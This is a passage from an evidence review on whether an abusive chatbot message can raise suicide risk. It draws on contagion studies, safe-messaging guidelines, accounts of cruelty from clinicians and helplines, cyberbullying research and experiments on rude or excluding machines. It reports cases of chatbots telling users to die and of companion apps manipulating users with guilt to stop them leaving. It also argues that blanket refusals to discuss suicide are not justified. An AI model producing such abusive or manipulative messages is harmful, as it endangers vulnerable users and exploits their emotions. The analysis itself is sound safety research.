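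A national count can also miss an effect that lasts only a few hours. Judging by the study of hospital patients described earlier, a negative interpersonal event might triple the risk of a suicide attempt over six hours. If the risk then returned to normal, the person's total risk over 28 days would be less than 2% higher. A chatbot message could therefore sharply raise a user's risk for an evening and still have an effect far too small for these studies to detect.

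The effect of celebrity coverage appears to last slightly longer than that. *Quantifying suicide contagion at population scale* (Shaman, Kandula and colleagues, 2024) adapts a model that epidemiologists use for infections. It divides the population into people who are not thinking about suicide, people who are, and people who have died by suicide and are still remembered. The team fitted the model to suicide deaths and calls to the national crisis line after Williams's death and after two celebrity suicides in 2018. In 2014, there was a rough tripling in the rate at which memories of the dead led people who were already suicidal to die by suicide. The rate at which those memories led other people to start thinking about suicide rose more than a thousandfold, from a very low level. Both rates were back to normal within two weeks, though the number of people with suicidal thoughts stayed high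 for longer.

The timing is more believable than the multiples, which depend on the model's structure. Shaman's team assumed that contagion normally accounts for 10% of suicides and used calls as a measure of suicidal thoughts, but calls can also increase because the news keeps showing the phone number.

### Does an abusive message work the same way?

Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues propose three mechanisms for the Werther effect: readers identify with the person who died, they learn about a method, and they come to see suicide as a normal response to difficulty. The meta-analysis gives some support to the first, because the effect was larger when the person who died was an entertainer, and to the second, because suicides by the reported method rose more than suicides overall. The evidence for the third is less direct.

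Hawley, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2022), in *Is the narrative the message?*, distinguish between two ways of identifying with a person who died, which are looking up to them and seeing oneself as similar to them in age, sex or circumstances. An isolated insult from a chatbot allows neither, because it doesn't involve anyone who has died. A role-play could include such a person, as Al Nowatzki's did on Nomi. A message in such a role-play is closer to what contagion research studies than Gemini's message was, even if its tone is affectionate.

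The known isolated messages also don't describe a suicide method. A chatbot reply that did would be a much more serious failure, whether rude or polite, because the 30% rise linked to reporting the method is the largest effect in the news meta-analysis.

Normalisation applies in part, because a message that tells a person to die presents death as a reasonable answer to their situation, which is one of the effects experts fear from careless news coverage. But news stories can also make suicide seem normal by showing, often repeatedly, that other people have chosen it. A single chatbot message contains no evidence of what other people do, and many readers will take it for a malfunction.

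The most important difference is that Gemini's message was addressed to Reddy personally, whereas news coverage is written for a general audience and leaves readers to connect it to their own lives. Contagion research doesn't measure the effect of being told to kill oneself, because news coverage doesn't urge readers to do so. Cases in which one person directly urges another to die are a closer match on this point.

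The figure of a few deaths per million is therefore a reference point, not an estimate for abusive messages. An abusive message is brief and includes neither an example of a suicide to imitate nor a method, which suggests a lower risk than saturation coverage of a celebrity's suicide. But it addresses the user directly, which suggests a higher risk, particularly for someone who already believes what it says. Studies of news or fiction can't show which of these differences matters more.

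### The safe-messaging guidelines

Safe messaging means speaking publicly about suicide in ways that avoid prompting further suicides. The World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP) publish the main international guidelines for journalists, most recently in 2023. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) lists the guidelines' 14 recommendations. Half of them also apply to almost any chatbot reply about suicide.

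| Where it applies | What the recommendations ask for |
|---|---|
| Any private reply about suicide | Say where to find help; give accurate facts about suicide and its prevention; describe how people cope and why seeking help matters; leave out methods; leave out locations; do not glamorise suicide, make it seem normal or offer it as a solution; do not put a death down to one cause |
| Conversations about a real death, or with someone affected by suicide | Take particular care with celebrities; take care with bereaved people and those who have been suicidal themselves; do not reveal what a suicide note said; do not supply photographs, recordings or links |
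| Publishing only | Do not lead with the story or keep repeating it; avoid sensational headlines; remember that the work can affect journalists too |

Some of these guidelines need adapting for chatbots. A journalist interviews a bereaved relative for a story, while a chatbot may be the only one the relative talks to that night, so a different kind of care is needed. A private reply has no front page, but the last row does apply to a company that publishes a statement about its own chatbot's message.

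The guidelines were written for journalists and contain no rule against telling readers to die, presumably because none seemed necessary. A message like Gemini's still clearly breaks the recommendation not to present suicide as a solution, and it does none of the helpful things in the first row. But a cruel reply could follow most of the prohibitions by naming no method, place or celebrity, so a safety filter that looked only for those details could miss it.

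### Do the guidelines work?

Scotti Requena and colleagues pooled 15 studies from 11 countries that compared reporting on suicide before and after guidelines for it came out. Fourteen of the studies measured the quality of reporting, which clearly improved on three recommendations. In relative terms, the proportion of stories that gave accurate information about suicide and its prevention rose by 56% (interval 30% to 88%), the proportion that left out the method rose by 33% (15% to 53%), and the proportion that avoided a single-cause explanation rose by 16% (2% to 33%). Stories that said where to find help became about three and a half times as common, but the interval, from 0.92 to 13.1 times, was too wide for any conclusion.

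Only three studies measured suicides, one in Austria and two in Canada. Their combined estimate was a 3% fall in suicides, with an interval from a 16% fall to an 11% rise, and their results differed greatly. The reduction was largest in Austria, especially in regions where journalists worked closely with the people who wrote the guidelines. Scotti Requena's team drew no firm conclusion about deaths. Several team members had worked on studies in the analysis, which is common in such a small field but is another reason for caution.

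Safe-messaging guidelines can change what people write, but their effect on deaths is unknown. Small changes in national suicide figures are hard to detect, so the weak result is not much evidence against the guidelines. Still, a chatbot company that follows them cannot claim that doing so has been proved to save lives. The company does have a practical advantage over groups that promote the guidelines to newspapers, because it can build the recommendations into its model's training and test thousands of replies before release, while those groups can only try to persuade editors.

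### Stories of coping

The Papageno effect is a fall in suicidal thoughts or acts after people encounter stories of others who coped with a crisis. It is named after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who prepares to take his own life until others talk him out of it. If the effect is real, words can lower suicide risk as well as raise it, and a chatbot that says nothing useful misses a chance to lower it.

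Hawley and colleagues looked for both effects in 6,367 articles about suicide published in the Toronto media market between 2011 and 2014. They classed 2,882 articles as potentially harmful because the articles covered a celebrity's suicide, or covered someone else's and included the method. They classed another 355 as potentially protective because these included content such as where to find help or how someone got through a crisis, and didn't mention any suicide or attempt. They compared suicides in the city in the week before each article with those in the four weeks after it. Suicides tended to rise or level off after the potentially harmful articles, fall after the potentially protective ones and barely change after the rest.

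That pattern would fit the idea that a story's content matters, but the study is weaker than its sample size suggests. Many articles appeared in the same week, so the team counted the same deaths as following several articles, both harmful and protective. It then treated the articles as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The number of protective articles also rose from 54 in 2011 to 130 in 2014, so other changes in the city during those years could have affected the comparison.

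Other evidence supports this. Sufrate-Sorzano, Di Nitto and colleagues (2023) summarised six systematic reviews in *Media Exposure of Suicidal Behaviour* and reported that messages of hope and of overcoming adversity had a protective effect in vulnerable groups for up to a month. Hawley's team also describes a song that the American rapper Logic named after the national crisis line's phone number. Calls to the line rose sharply after the song's release, and suicides were fewer in the periods when people discussed it most on social media.

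The protective stories in this research were mostly about people who had come through a crisis. A chatbot has no such experience to offer, though it can pass on real people's accounts and say where to find help. We can't assume that a chatbot's reply has a Papageno effect just because it is warm.

### Asking about suicide

Research does not support the common fear that asking someone about suicide will put the idea in their head. In *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?*, Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues (2014) reviewed 13 studies of adults and adolescents, and none found a statistically significant increase in suicidal ideation among people who were asked.

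*Evaluating Iatrogenic Risk of Youth Suicide Screening Programs* (Gould, Marrocco and colleagues, 2005) reports the best-known experiment, which involved 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State. Half the classes, chosen at random, answered a survey with questions about suicide, and the other half answered one without them. Two days later, the students who had been asked were no more distressed or suicidal than the others. Students with symptoms of depression or a past attempt seemed, if anything, slightly better off for having been asked.

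These studies give little support to the fear that asking someone about suicide plants the idea. But they mostly measured thoughts and distress over short periods, and they were far too small to detect a change in deaths. Participants had also agreed to take part, and researchers were usually ready to help anyone who disclosed a serious risk, so the findings may not apply to a chatbot that asks about suicide and then handles the answer badly.

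Contagion research therefore doesn't justify a chatbot's refusal to discuss suicide. The clearest risks come from particular content, especially details of a method and glamorised accounts of a death, which a company can block without banning the subject. A blanket refusal also prevents the chatbot from giving accurate information, sharing accounts of recovery or asking whether the user is safe. Someone who has just admitted to wanting to die may take a sudden change of subject as a rejection, although this research did not test that.

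Avoiding the subject of suicide would also do little to prevent isolated abusive messages. The users in the Gemini and Yuanbao cases were asking for help with homework, coding and greeting cards, so a rule that steers the chatbot away whenever a user mentions suicide would not have applied. After a message like Gemini's, the rule could even be counterproductive, because it would stop the chatbot from asking whether the user was having thoughts of suicide.

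## What follows when a clinician, a helpline worker or a peer says something cruel?

A nurse, a helpline worker or a classmate can insult a vulnerable person directly, which a news story cannot do. People insulted this way often describe deeper shame, and many say they became less willing to seek help. Some say they harmed themselves again. There is very little evidence on whether a single cruel remark has led to a death, and none of the studies could have detected such a death.

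### Contempt in the emergency department

Some of the most detailed accounts come from an online forum that ran for 14 weeks in 2009. Its organisers wanted young people who self-harm to talk on equal terms with newly qualified health professionals, but most of the professionals never took part. *Needs and fears of young people presenting at accident and emergency department* (Owens, Hansford and colleagues, 2016) analyses what 31 of the young people wrote, unprompted, about emergency care. They were aged 16 to 25. Thirty were female, and 17 had harmed themselves in the past week.

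Most participants went to hospital only when they could not treat an injury themselves, and they arrived feeling ashamed and undeserving. Some said staff had called them selfish or accused them of taking time from real patients. Several said they were more likely to self-harm after such a visit, and one had felt like going home to make a more determined attempt on her life. Others stopped going, including one who then had repeated infections in untreated wounds. Owens and colleagues describe a cycle in which people delay seeking care because they feel ashamed, contempt from staff confirms their shame, and they harm themselves again. One participant had never been to an emergency department because of other people's "horror stories", which suggests that cruel treatment can also deter people who only hear about it.

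*'Relieved to be seen'* (Quinlivan, Gorman and colleagues, 2021), a larger survey, found the same pattern. In it, 88 patients and 14 carers in England wrote about psychosocial assessments, the interviews about mental state and circumstances that hospitals should offer after self-harm. Over a third said the process had harmed them or left them feeling worse. Over a third also said they were now less likely to seek help or cooperate with an assessment, or more likely to leave without one. A few linked a bad visit to further self-harm.

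One woman in that survey described both good and bad visits. Staff had remarked on her scars and told her she was wasting time. She said that after kinder assessments she hated herself less, looked after her injuries better and was less likely to self-harm in the following days. This is roughly the comparison a case-crossover study makes, but she was relying on memory, and staff may have been less patient on the nights when she was most distressed.

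*How do professionals and non-professionals respond to non-suicidal self-injury?* (Tan, Shahwan and colleagues, 2024) is based on interviews with 20 psychiatric outpatients in Singapore, aged 17 to 29. Three described harsh or judgmental professionals. One said that disparaging remarks were "very triggering" and led people to go back and hurt themselves. Another stopped attending the hospital after a doctor asked whether she thought her self-injury was responsible.

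These accounts cannot show how often a cruel remark leads to self-harm. People with bad experiences have more reason to volunteer for such research, and they may remember a visit differently after a relapse. The research had no comparison group of similar patients who were treated courteously. The remarks also came with other bad treatment, such as waits of many hours or a refusal of pain relief, so it is impossible to isolate the effect of the words. A clinician's contempt can also have practical consequences that a stranger's insult does not have.

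Shame also affects how patients interpret what staff do. One forum participant complained of being left in an out-of-the-way cubicle. Owens and colleagues point out that staff may have meant to give such patients privacy, as national guidance recommends, and that someone who arrives feeling like rubbish may see hostility where there is none. The accounts may therefore overstate how often staff were cruel, but the distress was real. Someone who sees contempt in a neutral act is also unlikely to dismiss an openly hostile message.

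Some of the harm came from replies that were not hostile. One of Tan's interviewees said that a doctor's breezy reassurance made her feel she was not being taken seriously, which made her want to hurt herself more. In *How Do Young Women Perceive Adult Responses to the Disclosure of Their Self-Harm*, a participant said that when a clinician suggested an alternative to self-harm and it didn't work, that became another reason to self-harm. If polite but unhelpful replies can have this effect, researchers cannot assume that cruelty explains every bad outcome after a cruel remark.

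*Experiences of care for self-harm in the emergency department* (O'Keeffe, Suzuki and colleagues, 2021) covers 19 patients, 8 carers and 52 practitioners. Practitioners said they felt powerless to help people who kept returning, and some described becoming "hardened". One young patient had overheard nurses calling her attention-seeking and crazy. Patients said that a single short conversation with someone who listened could give them hope, an effect practitioners tended to underestimate.

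### Helpline calls with an observer on the line

Helplines offer better evidence because researchers can listen to the conversation instead of relying on the caller's memory. In the largest early study, *Comparing models of helper behavior to actual practice in telephone crisis intervention* (2007), Mishara and colleagues monitored 2,611 calls to 14 centres in an American crisis network. Observers listened silently and rated the helper's behaviour and the caller's state at the beginning and end of the call. Their ratings agreed closely with one another.

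*The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) summarises the results for 1,431 crisis calls. Callers improved somewhat on average, although many measures did not change. Empathy, respect and a collaborative approach were associated with better outcomes and fewer hang-ups. In 15.6% of the calls, or about 220, the helper fell below the minimum acceptable standard, for example by showing no empathy or respect. In four calls, the helper told the caller to go ahead and end his life.

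Those four calls are the closest human equivalent to Gemini's message. They were about one in 360 of the crisis calls, a high rate for a suicide prevention service. The review does not report what happened to the callers, and four people would be too few to measure a change in risk anyway. If one in a hundred such callers would have attempted suicide within a day without the remark, and the remark doubled that risk, the expected number of additional attempts among the four would be 0.04.

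Empathy could also be linked to better outcomes because calm, cooperative callers are easier to treat warmly. A randomised trial in the same review largely avoids this problem. Centres in the national Lifeline network introduced a suicide-intervention course for counsellors at different times, and observers monitored 1,507 calls. Callers who spoke to trained counsellors had higher odds of seeming less suicidal by the end of the call (odds ratio 1.74, 95% confidence interval 1.39 to 2.18). This suggests that a helper can change a caller's state in a single conversation, at least for the length of the call. But the trial compared good practice with ordinary practice, so it did not test the effect of cruelty, and it did not measure suicidal acts.

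Some callers get worse during a call. Observers of 1,206 calls in Quebec rated how close each caller was to acting, from thinking about suicide without a plan to having decided to act within a day. The rating rose in 7.8% of calls, fell in 16% and stayed the same in the rest. It rose in 12.2% of calls taken by helpers with less than 140 hours of experience and in 5.4% of those taken by more experienced helpers. Some of these increases may come from callers disclosing more as they talk, because a caller who first mentions a plan after ten minutes will seem to have got worse.

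Newer evidence from callers is much more positive. In *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025) interviewed 437 suicidal callers about two weeks after their calls. Almost all (97.7%) said the call had helped, and 88.1% said it had stopped them from killing themselves, at least to some extent. Three said it had made things a little worse, and none said it had made things a lot worse.

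This sample was unlikely to include anyone a helper had insulted. Counsellors chose whom to invite at the end of the call, so callers who hung up early could not take part. The study also excluded calls that needed emergency services. Even in this favourable sample, 40.8% had thought about suicide again since the call. Those who rated their counsellor more highly were less likely to have had these thoughts, but callers who are recovering may remember their counsellor more kindly.

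*An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (2007) found that a caller's intent to die at the end of the call was the best predictor of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in the following weeks. If a cruel reply strengthens that intent, the effect might outlast the conversation. However, intent at the end of a call may only reflect how ill the caller already was.

A helper can also do damage without saying anything cruel. In interviews for *Put your personality into the call*, men said an emotionless voice could make them feel burdensome and unwelcome, which is the belief at the centre of Joiner's theory. Callers in *Availability and consumer experience of mental health crisis services in Australia* reported largely positive experiences. The bad ones mostly involved staff who seemed judgmental or more interested in completing a risk assessment than in the caller.

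### Hurtful messages from peers

Cyberbullying is the closest match in form to an abusive chatbot message, since the victim reads hostile words on a screen. *Self-Harm, Suicidal Behaviours, and Cyberbullying in Children and Young People* is a review of 26 independent studies with 156,384 participants under 25. Victims of cyberbullying had higher odds than other young people of self-harm (odds ratio 2.35, interval 1.65 to 3.34), suicidal ideation (2.15, interval 1.70 to 2.71) and suicide attempts (2.57, interval 1.69 to 3.90). None of the studies measured deaths by suicide separately.

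The review treats these odds ratios as if they compared likelihoods, saying for example that victims were "2.35 times as likely" to self-harm. That overstates the difference when an outcome is common. If 15% of other young people had suicidal thoughts, an odds ratio of 2.15 would mean that about 27% of victims did, or 1.8 times the rate.

It is also unclear how much of the association the bullying causes. Of the 33 articles in the review, 28 reported surveys that asked about bullying and suicidal behaviour at the same time. Depressed or isolated children may attract more bullying and remember more of it. Young people who bullied others online also had slightly higher odds of suicidal behaviour (1.21), which suggests part of the association comes from circumstances that bullies and victims share.

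Studies that follow children over time find smaller effects. AIFS's *Long-term effects of cyberbullying victimisation on child and adolescent mental health* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 27 such studies, which found a weak overall association between cyberbullying and later mental health symptoms. In *Cyberbullying, mental health, and substance use experimentation among early adolescents*, victims scored only a tenth of a standard deviation higher on depression a year later, although the association with suicidal behaviour was strong.

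Most of this research provides little evidence about a single message, because bullying usually means repeated hostility. The review of 26 studies excluded one that measured whether people had ever felt hurt by a message online, partly because the answer might refer to only one occasion. *Associations of bullying victimisation in different frequencies and types with suicidal behaviours* compares frequencies of bullying among 151,184 pupils in 40 low- and middle-income countries. The odds of suicidal behaviour rose with the number of days of bullying in the past month. Pupils bullied on 20 or more days had 2.31 times the odds of suicidal ideation of those not bullied at all.

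A survey of 70,451 pupils in Iowa comes closer to the question. In *Sadness, hopelessness and suicide attempts in bullying*, Newman, Alexander and Rovers (2023) compared pupils who had not experienced a given kind of bullying in the past 30 days with those who had experienced it once and those who had experienced it several times. The table gives some of their odds ratios for a suicide attempt in the past year, with 95% confidence intervals.

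| Experience in the past 30 days | Once | 3–5 times | 11 or more times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received a threatening or hurtful electronic message | 1.35 (1.16–1.58) | 1.70 (1.34–2.14) | 1.61 (1.24–2.08) |
| Called names or teased in a hurtful way | 1.06 (0.92–1.22) | 1.36 (1.16–1.59) | 1.37 (1.15–1.64) |
| Mocked for sexual orientation or gender identity | 2.25 (1.87–2.70) | 2.23 (1.71–2.88) | 2.84 (2.26–3.57) |
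| Mocked for religion | 0.90 (0.74–1.10) | 1.01 (0.74–1.36) | 0.51 (0.37–0.71) |

The survey cannot show that one hurtful message caused the 35% higher odds of a suicide attempt in the first row, because it asked about bullying in the past month but attempts in the past year. If the attempts were spread evenly over the year, about eleven in twelve happened before that month, so a message received during it could not have caused them. The pupils who reported one message may also have received many others in earlier months.

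The figure is also hard to believe as the effect of one message. About 5% of all the pupils reported an attempt, and an odds ratio of 1.35 would raise that to about 6.6%, or 16 more pupils per thousand. The last row is doubtful too, since frequent mockery of a child's religion surely does not halve the risk of an attempt. Newman and colleagues entered ten overlapping kinds of bullying into one statistical model, which can produce odd results like this.

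More cautiously, receiving a hurtful message can be read as a sign of vulnerability. Pupils who receive even one are more likely than others to have already attempted suicide, so hostile messages from peers tend to reach people at higher risk. A chatbot's random output would not disproportionately reach such people.

### When urging someone to die becomes a crime

Criminal cases are the clearest examples of one person urging another to die, and the best-known ones involve long relationships. In 2017, a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter over the 2014 death of her boyfriend, when she was 17 and he was 18. They had met in 2012 and stayed in touch mostly by text and phone. He had a history of depression and had attempted suicide before. In the days before his death, Carter repeatedly pressed him by text to go through with his plan.

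The judge based the conviction on a phone call rather than on those texts. In the call, Carter told her boyfriend to continue after he had become frightened and stopped. The state's highest court upheld the verdict in 2019. The case gives some support to the idea that one instruction at the worst possible moment can matter more than all the messages before it. But he had known Carter for two years and trusted her, and the main evidence for what she said on the call was her own later message to a friend. The finding of legal causation is also a judgment about responsibility, not an estimate of how likely he was to survive without the call.

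The second case, also from Massachusetts, involved far more messages. In 2021, Inyoung You pleaded guilty to involuntary manslaughter over the death of her boyfriend of about 18 months, a university student. Prosecutors said she had sent him more than 47,000 texts in the last two months of his life, nearly 800 a day, and that many of them were abusive or told him to die.

Prosecutors need evidence of intent or recklessness, which a long record of messages can provide. A stranger's single cruel remark would rarely lead to charges, even if it had contributed to a death, so these cases do not show that only prolonged abuse is dangerous. Still, neither case resembles a hostile sentence in the middle of a homework session.

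### How much a few kind words can do

If a few cruel words can greatly change the risk of suicide, we might expect a few kind ones to have some effect too. Researchers can test the effect of kind words ethically, and have done so in randomised trials of brief contacts such as letters, postcards and phone calls.

Jerome Motto, an American psychiatrist, ran the first large trial, which he and the statistician Alan Bostrom reported in 2001. Its 843 participants had been in hospital for depression or a suicidal crisis and had then declined further treatment. Half, chosen at random, received short letters at least four times a year for five years. The letters expressed concern and demanded nothing. Suicides were significantly less common in this group for the first two years. The difference then gradually shrank and had disappeared by the fourteenth year.

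Later trials have been less encouraging. A 2015 meta-analysis led by the epidemiologist Allison Milner found that people who received brief contacts had slightly lower odds of another episode of self-harm or a suicide attempt (odds ratio 0.87), but the confidence interval, 0.74 to 1.04, was also consistent with no effect. The odds ratio for deaths by suicide was 0.58, with an interval of 0.24 to 1.38, which is compatible with a large reduction or a moderate increase. But the number of repeat episodes per person fell by about a third, so the contacts may have helped some people who harmed themselves often.

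These results also show that people's accounts of what affected them can differ greatly from measured effects. Gould and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 80% of the people interviewed after receiving follow-up calls from a crisis line believed the calls had stopped them from killing themselves. If brief contacts prevented suicidal acts on that scale, the trials would have found a very large effect. The comparison is inexact because most of the trials used letters and postcards rather than calls, but it suggests that people are poor judges of what would have happened otherwise. Patients who say that a cruel remark made them harm themselves may also be wrong about its effect.

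Comparing kind words with cruel ones is only a rough check. People in these trials were usually contacted more than once, which should have a stronger effect than one message, but the contacts followed a schedule and did not necessarily come during a crisis. An insult may also hurt more than a kind letter helps. The trials are evidence that a single hostile message is unlikely to greatly increase the risk for the average vulnerable reader, but they are much weaker evidence about someone who receives it within minutes of a possible attempt.

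### Which harm is best supported

The evidence is strongest for distress. Patients in England and Singapore described it in similar terms, and people can report their own shame or fear without knowing what would have happened otherwise. The helpline trial adds experimental evidence that a helper's conduct affects how a caller feels by the end of a single conversation.

Some people then stop seeking help, which is easy to overlook because nothing visible happens at the time. The evidence is mostly self-reported, but several participants described what they had actually done, such as leaving wounds untreated or no longer going to a hospital. The damage may come months later, when the person is in another crisis and decides not to call anyone. People who only hear about the incident could also be affected, like the forum participant who stayed away from hospitals because of other people's stories.

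The evidence on self-harm is weaker. A cruel remark probably leads some people to harm themselves when they are already ashamed and have self-harmed before. Their accounts are consistent, and the mechanism is plausible. But nobody has counted how many people hear such remarks and do not harm themselves, so there is no basis for estimating the percentage who do.

No study has directly estimated the effect of one remark on the risk of death. The cyberbullying review had no separate data on suicides, the helpline studies were too small, and the two prosecutions followed long relationships. All of this evidence is compatible with a very small increase in risk, and also with no increase for most people. It does not rule out a larger increase for a few people who are already close to attempting suicide.

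## Does an insult from a machine hurt less than one from a person?

In experiments, many people feel excluded or annoyed by a machine even when they know what it is, though probably less than they would by a person. They could reasonably dismiss a chatbot's insult, because it doesn't tell them what another person thinks of them, as it would if a nurse called them a time-waster. But most of this research used students or other healthy volunteers, mild rudeness and ratings made within minutes. Those conditions are very different from a chatbot asking a vulnerable user to die.

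### Two predictions

Skowron, Rank and colleagues (2014), in *Applying a Text-Based Affective Dialogue System in Psychological Research*, describe two rival predictions. Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon, who studied how people treat computers, argued that people respond socially to anything that gives enough social cues, such as using words, responding to the user and filling a role that a person usually fills. A chatbot does all three, so its insults should hurt about as much as a person's. The psychologist Jim Blascovich's threshold model predicts a weaker response, because an agent that people know is artificial falls below the threshold at which its judgment matters to them.

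There is some evidence that an insult from a machine hurts less than one from a person, and some that it doesn't. *Mobile Health Interventions* (Grekin, Beatty and Ondersma, 2019) describes an experiment in which a computer praised people's suggestions in a guessing game. The researchers told one group that the praise was preprogrammed and had nothing to do with their suggestions. These players still felt better than players who received a neutral message, and about as good as those who thought the praise was sincere. So insults can presumably hurt people even when they know the insults are preprogrammed.

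Results from the ultimatum game support the threshold model. In this game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Skowron and colleagues cite a 2003 study in which people reacted much less negatively to a computer in this game than to a human. Grekin and colleagues take a position between the two views, concluding that social reactions to computers are real and consistent but smaller than reactions to people.

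### When a computer leaves someone out

The best-known experiments on rejection by a machine use Cyberball, a game in which a participant tosses a virtual ball with two other players. In the exclusion version, the others soon stop throwing to the participant. Zadro and colleagues (2004), in *How low can you go?*, convinced some participants that they were playing against a computer and found that exclusion had a "comparable negative impact" on them and on those who believed they were playing with people. According to Grekin and colleagues' summary, participants who received the ball only once or twice were angrier than those who received it often, and felt less belonging, self-esteem, control and meaning. This happened even when they knew they were playing a computer and the researchers had told them that the throws followed a script.

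Donate, Marques and colleagues (2017) came across a similar result by accident in *Ostracism via virtual chat room*. Women in Brazil exchanged questions online with a computer program posing as two people they had just met. Excluded participants received questions in 15% of rounds, and the others in 33%. The team left seven women out of the main analysis for suspecting the chat was fake, but noted that those in the exclusion group had still reported high pain scores. Seven people are too few to prove much, but the observation fits Zadro's finding that disbelief offers limited protection.

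On Donate's seven-point scales, excluded women rated their sense of belonging much lower than the others did, at 3.4 compared with 5.0. Their anger averaged only 1.6, compared with 1.1, so they were barely angry even if the difference was statistically clear.

Partial exclusion by a machine may not affect mood. Skowron's team put 85 students into 15-minute online chats, each with another student and a chatbot bartender. In each chat, the bartender gave one student short answers, never started a conversation with them and ignored some of their later messages. Students clearly noticed the difference in attention, but the emotions they reported did not differ between the two groups. The students who got less attention still had a human to talk to, which may have softened the effect. In *Beyond Attention* (2025), an experiment in which a robot excluded people, feeling excluded accounted for the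 damage to participants' psychological needs but not for changes in their mood.

Timing may explain part of the disagreement between the two predictions. Donate and colleagues describe a theory in which people first react to exclusion automatically, then think about why it happened and what the other party meant. Knowing that a machine was responsible might barely soften the first reaction but speed up recovery. Most experiments collect ratings immediately afterwards, so they cannot test this. Fast recovery would protect most users, but perhaps not someone already close to a suicide attempt, since some survivors report only minutes between the decision and the attempt.

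### Rude chatbots

Being left out of a game differs from being insulted, and few researchers have deliberately made chatbots rude. Skowron and colleagues did so in 2014 with a system that was primitive by current standards. They had 48 students chat for two minutes each with a neutral version and a hostile one. The hostile version told one student that he or she looked underage and called Germany "pathetic".

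The students preferred the hostile version. On seven-point scales, they rated their enjoyment at 5.2 for the hostile system and 3.6 for the neutral one, and their trust at 5.4 and 4.1. They also reported more negative emotional change after the neutral chat. Another 34 students who read the conversations clearly judged the hostile system to be ruder. But in a smaller repeat of the experiment, participants rated the neutral system ruder, at 5.1 compared with 3.0 for the hostile one.

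This result is hard to believe for a system that asked polite questions about food. Swapped labels in the data would produce the same pattern, although Skowron's team reports no such error. The team suggests that the very short chats and the informal setting made rudeness entertaining. In their earlier experiment, with seven-minute chats and a bartender character, ratings had followed the expected order. In the later experiment, the students also used fewer positive words with the hostile system, which doesn't match their ratings. At most, this experiment shows that two minutes of rudeness from an obviously artificial partner can amuse healthy students.

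Ludlage (2026) ran a more recent test for *Does it matter who is rude?*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University. She randomly assigned 104 people to a four-minute chat with a polite or a rude partner, and told some that the partner was a chatbot and others that it was another participant. The partner was always OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which replied at human typing speed to people who had been told it was a person. Afterwards, participants rated their emotions from 1 to 5.

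| Emotion | Told it was a chatbot: polite, rude (rise) | Told it was a human: polite, rude (rise) |
|---|---|---|
| Negative emotions overall | 1.75, 2.65 (0.90) | 1.79, 3.20 (1.41) |
| Anger | 1.49, 2.64 (1.15) | 1.58, 3.65 (2.07) |
| Distress | 2.03, 2.64 (0.61) | 2.37, 3.10 (0.73) |
| Guilt | 1.57, 2.00 (0.43) | 1.46, 2.20 (0.74) |

In Ludlage's study, tone had a larger effect than who people thought they were talking to. She concludes that tone matters far more, but her data don't show that identity is unimportant. Rudeness raised negative emotions about two thirds as much when people thought it came from a chatbot as when they thought it came from a person. The difference was 0.51 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.14 to 1.15 when calculated from her means and standard deviations. This is compatible with either no difference or a person's rudeness hurting much more. Ten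 of the 44 people who were told their partner was human also said they doubted this, which would tend to shrink any real difference.

Anger was the only emotion that was clearly higher overall when people thought the partner was human. This makes sense if anger depends on believing that someone meant the insult. The evidence for a difference is weaker for distress and guilt, which are closer to the shame that patients described after contempt from hospital staff. This contrast is only tentative evidence, because the comparison covered twelve emotions with only 20 to 35 people in each group.

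The thesis is weak evidence because it is undergraduate work with a small sample of mostly young, well-educated people. Ludlage also told the model not to use slurs, threats or hateful content. The rude chatbot challenged and dismissed people, but it never told them they were worthless. Some participants found it funny or "sassy", while others felt annoyed or sad. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) tested different styles of chatbot feedback, and some people in that study also called a challenging chatbot rude, while one compared it to a "comedic routine" and others doubted its competence. Many readers would probably also take a bizarre insult as a sign that the software was broken.

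*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports better experiments on a related kind of message, the replies companion chatbots give when a user says goodbye. In 37% of 1,200 test farewells on popular apps, the chatbot tried to keep the user from leaving, for example with guilt or a hint about something it had yet to reveal. In preregistered experiments with 3,300 American adults, such messages increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times, because of anger and curiosity, not enjoyment.

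One emotionally loaded line from a chatbot can anger people and change what they do next. This finding rests on far more data than the Leiden thesis, but the only change in behaviour was that people kept typing, which takes almost no effort.

### An experiment with adolescents who self-harm

None of these experiments recruited people at raised risk of self-harm. *Effects of experimental ostracism on cortisol, autonomic regulation, and affective states* (Goreis, Lozar and colleagues, 2026) did, although the participants were excluded by people rather than a machine. The Vienna team studied 50 adolescents aged 14 to 18 who had injured themselves without suicidal intent on at least five days in the past year. Each sat at a table and rolled a tennis ball back and forth for six minutes with two young women, who were research assistants posing as fellow participants. In half of the sessions, chosen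 at random, the women stopped passing the ball to the participant soon after the first minute.

The excluded adolescents felt much more ignored than the included ones. Their sense of belonging and of meaningful existence was more than one standard deviation lower, and their mood was about 0.7 of a standard deviation lower. Self-esteem did not differ between the groups. Heart rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats, usually falls under stress. It fell in the excluded group and rose in the included group. The stress hormone cortisol declined in both groups over the session, but more slowly in the excluded group.

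Ratings of stress, tension and the urge to self-harm showed no clear difference between the groups. Urges averaged 25 on a scale from 0 to 100 beforehand and stayed similar afterwards. This is mildly reassuring. Being shunned face to face by two people should be harder to dismiss than a chatbot's output, so if it does not noticeably raise urges in young people who self-harm, a single abusive message from a chatbot is unlikely to do so in most of them.

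These findings are only partly reassuring. With 25 adolescents per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change in urges, and the result for urges (p = 0.086) was fairly close to the usual threshold for significance. Goreis and colleagues also note that studies of daily life do link interpersonal events to self-injury. A ball game with strangers matters less than a rejection in a participant's own life, and nobody told the participants they were a burden. The team excluded adolescents who were acutely suicidal, for ethical reasons, so the experiment did not test the people for whom an abusive message would be most dangerous.

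### Attachment, authority and isolation

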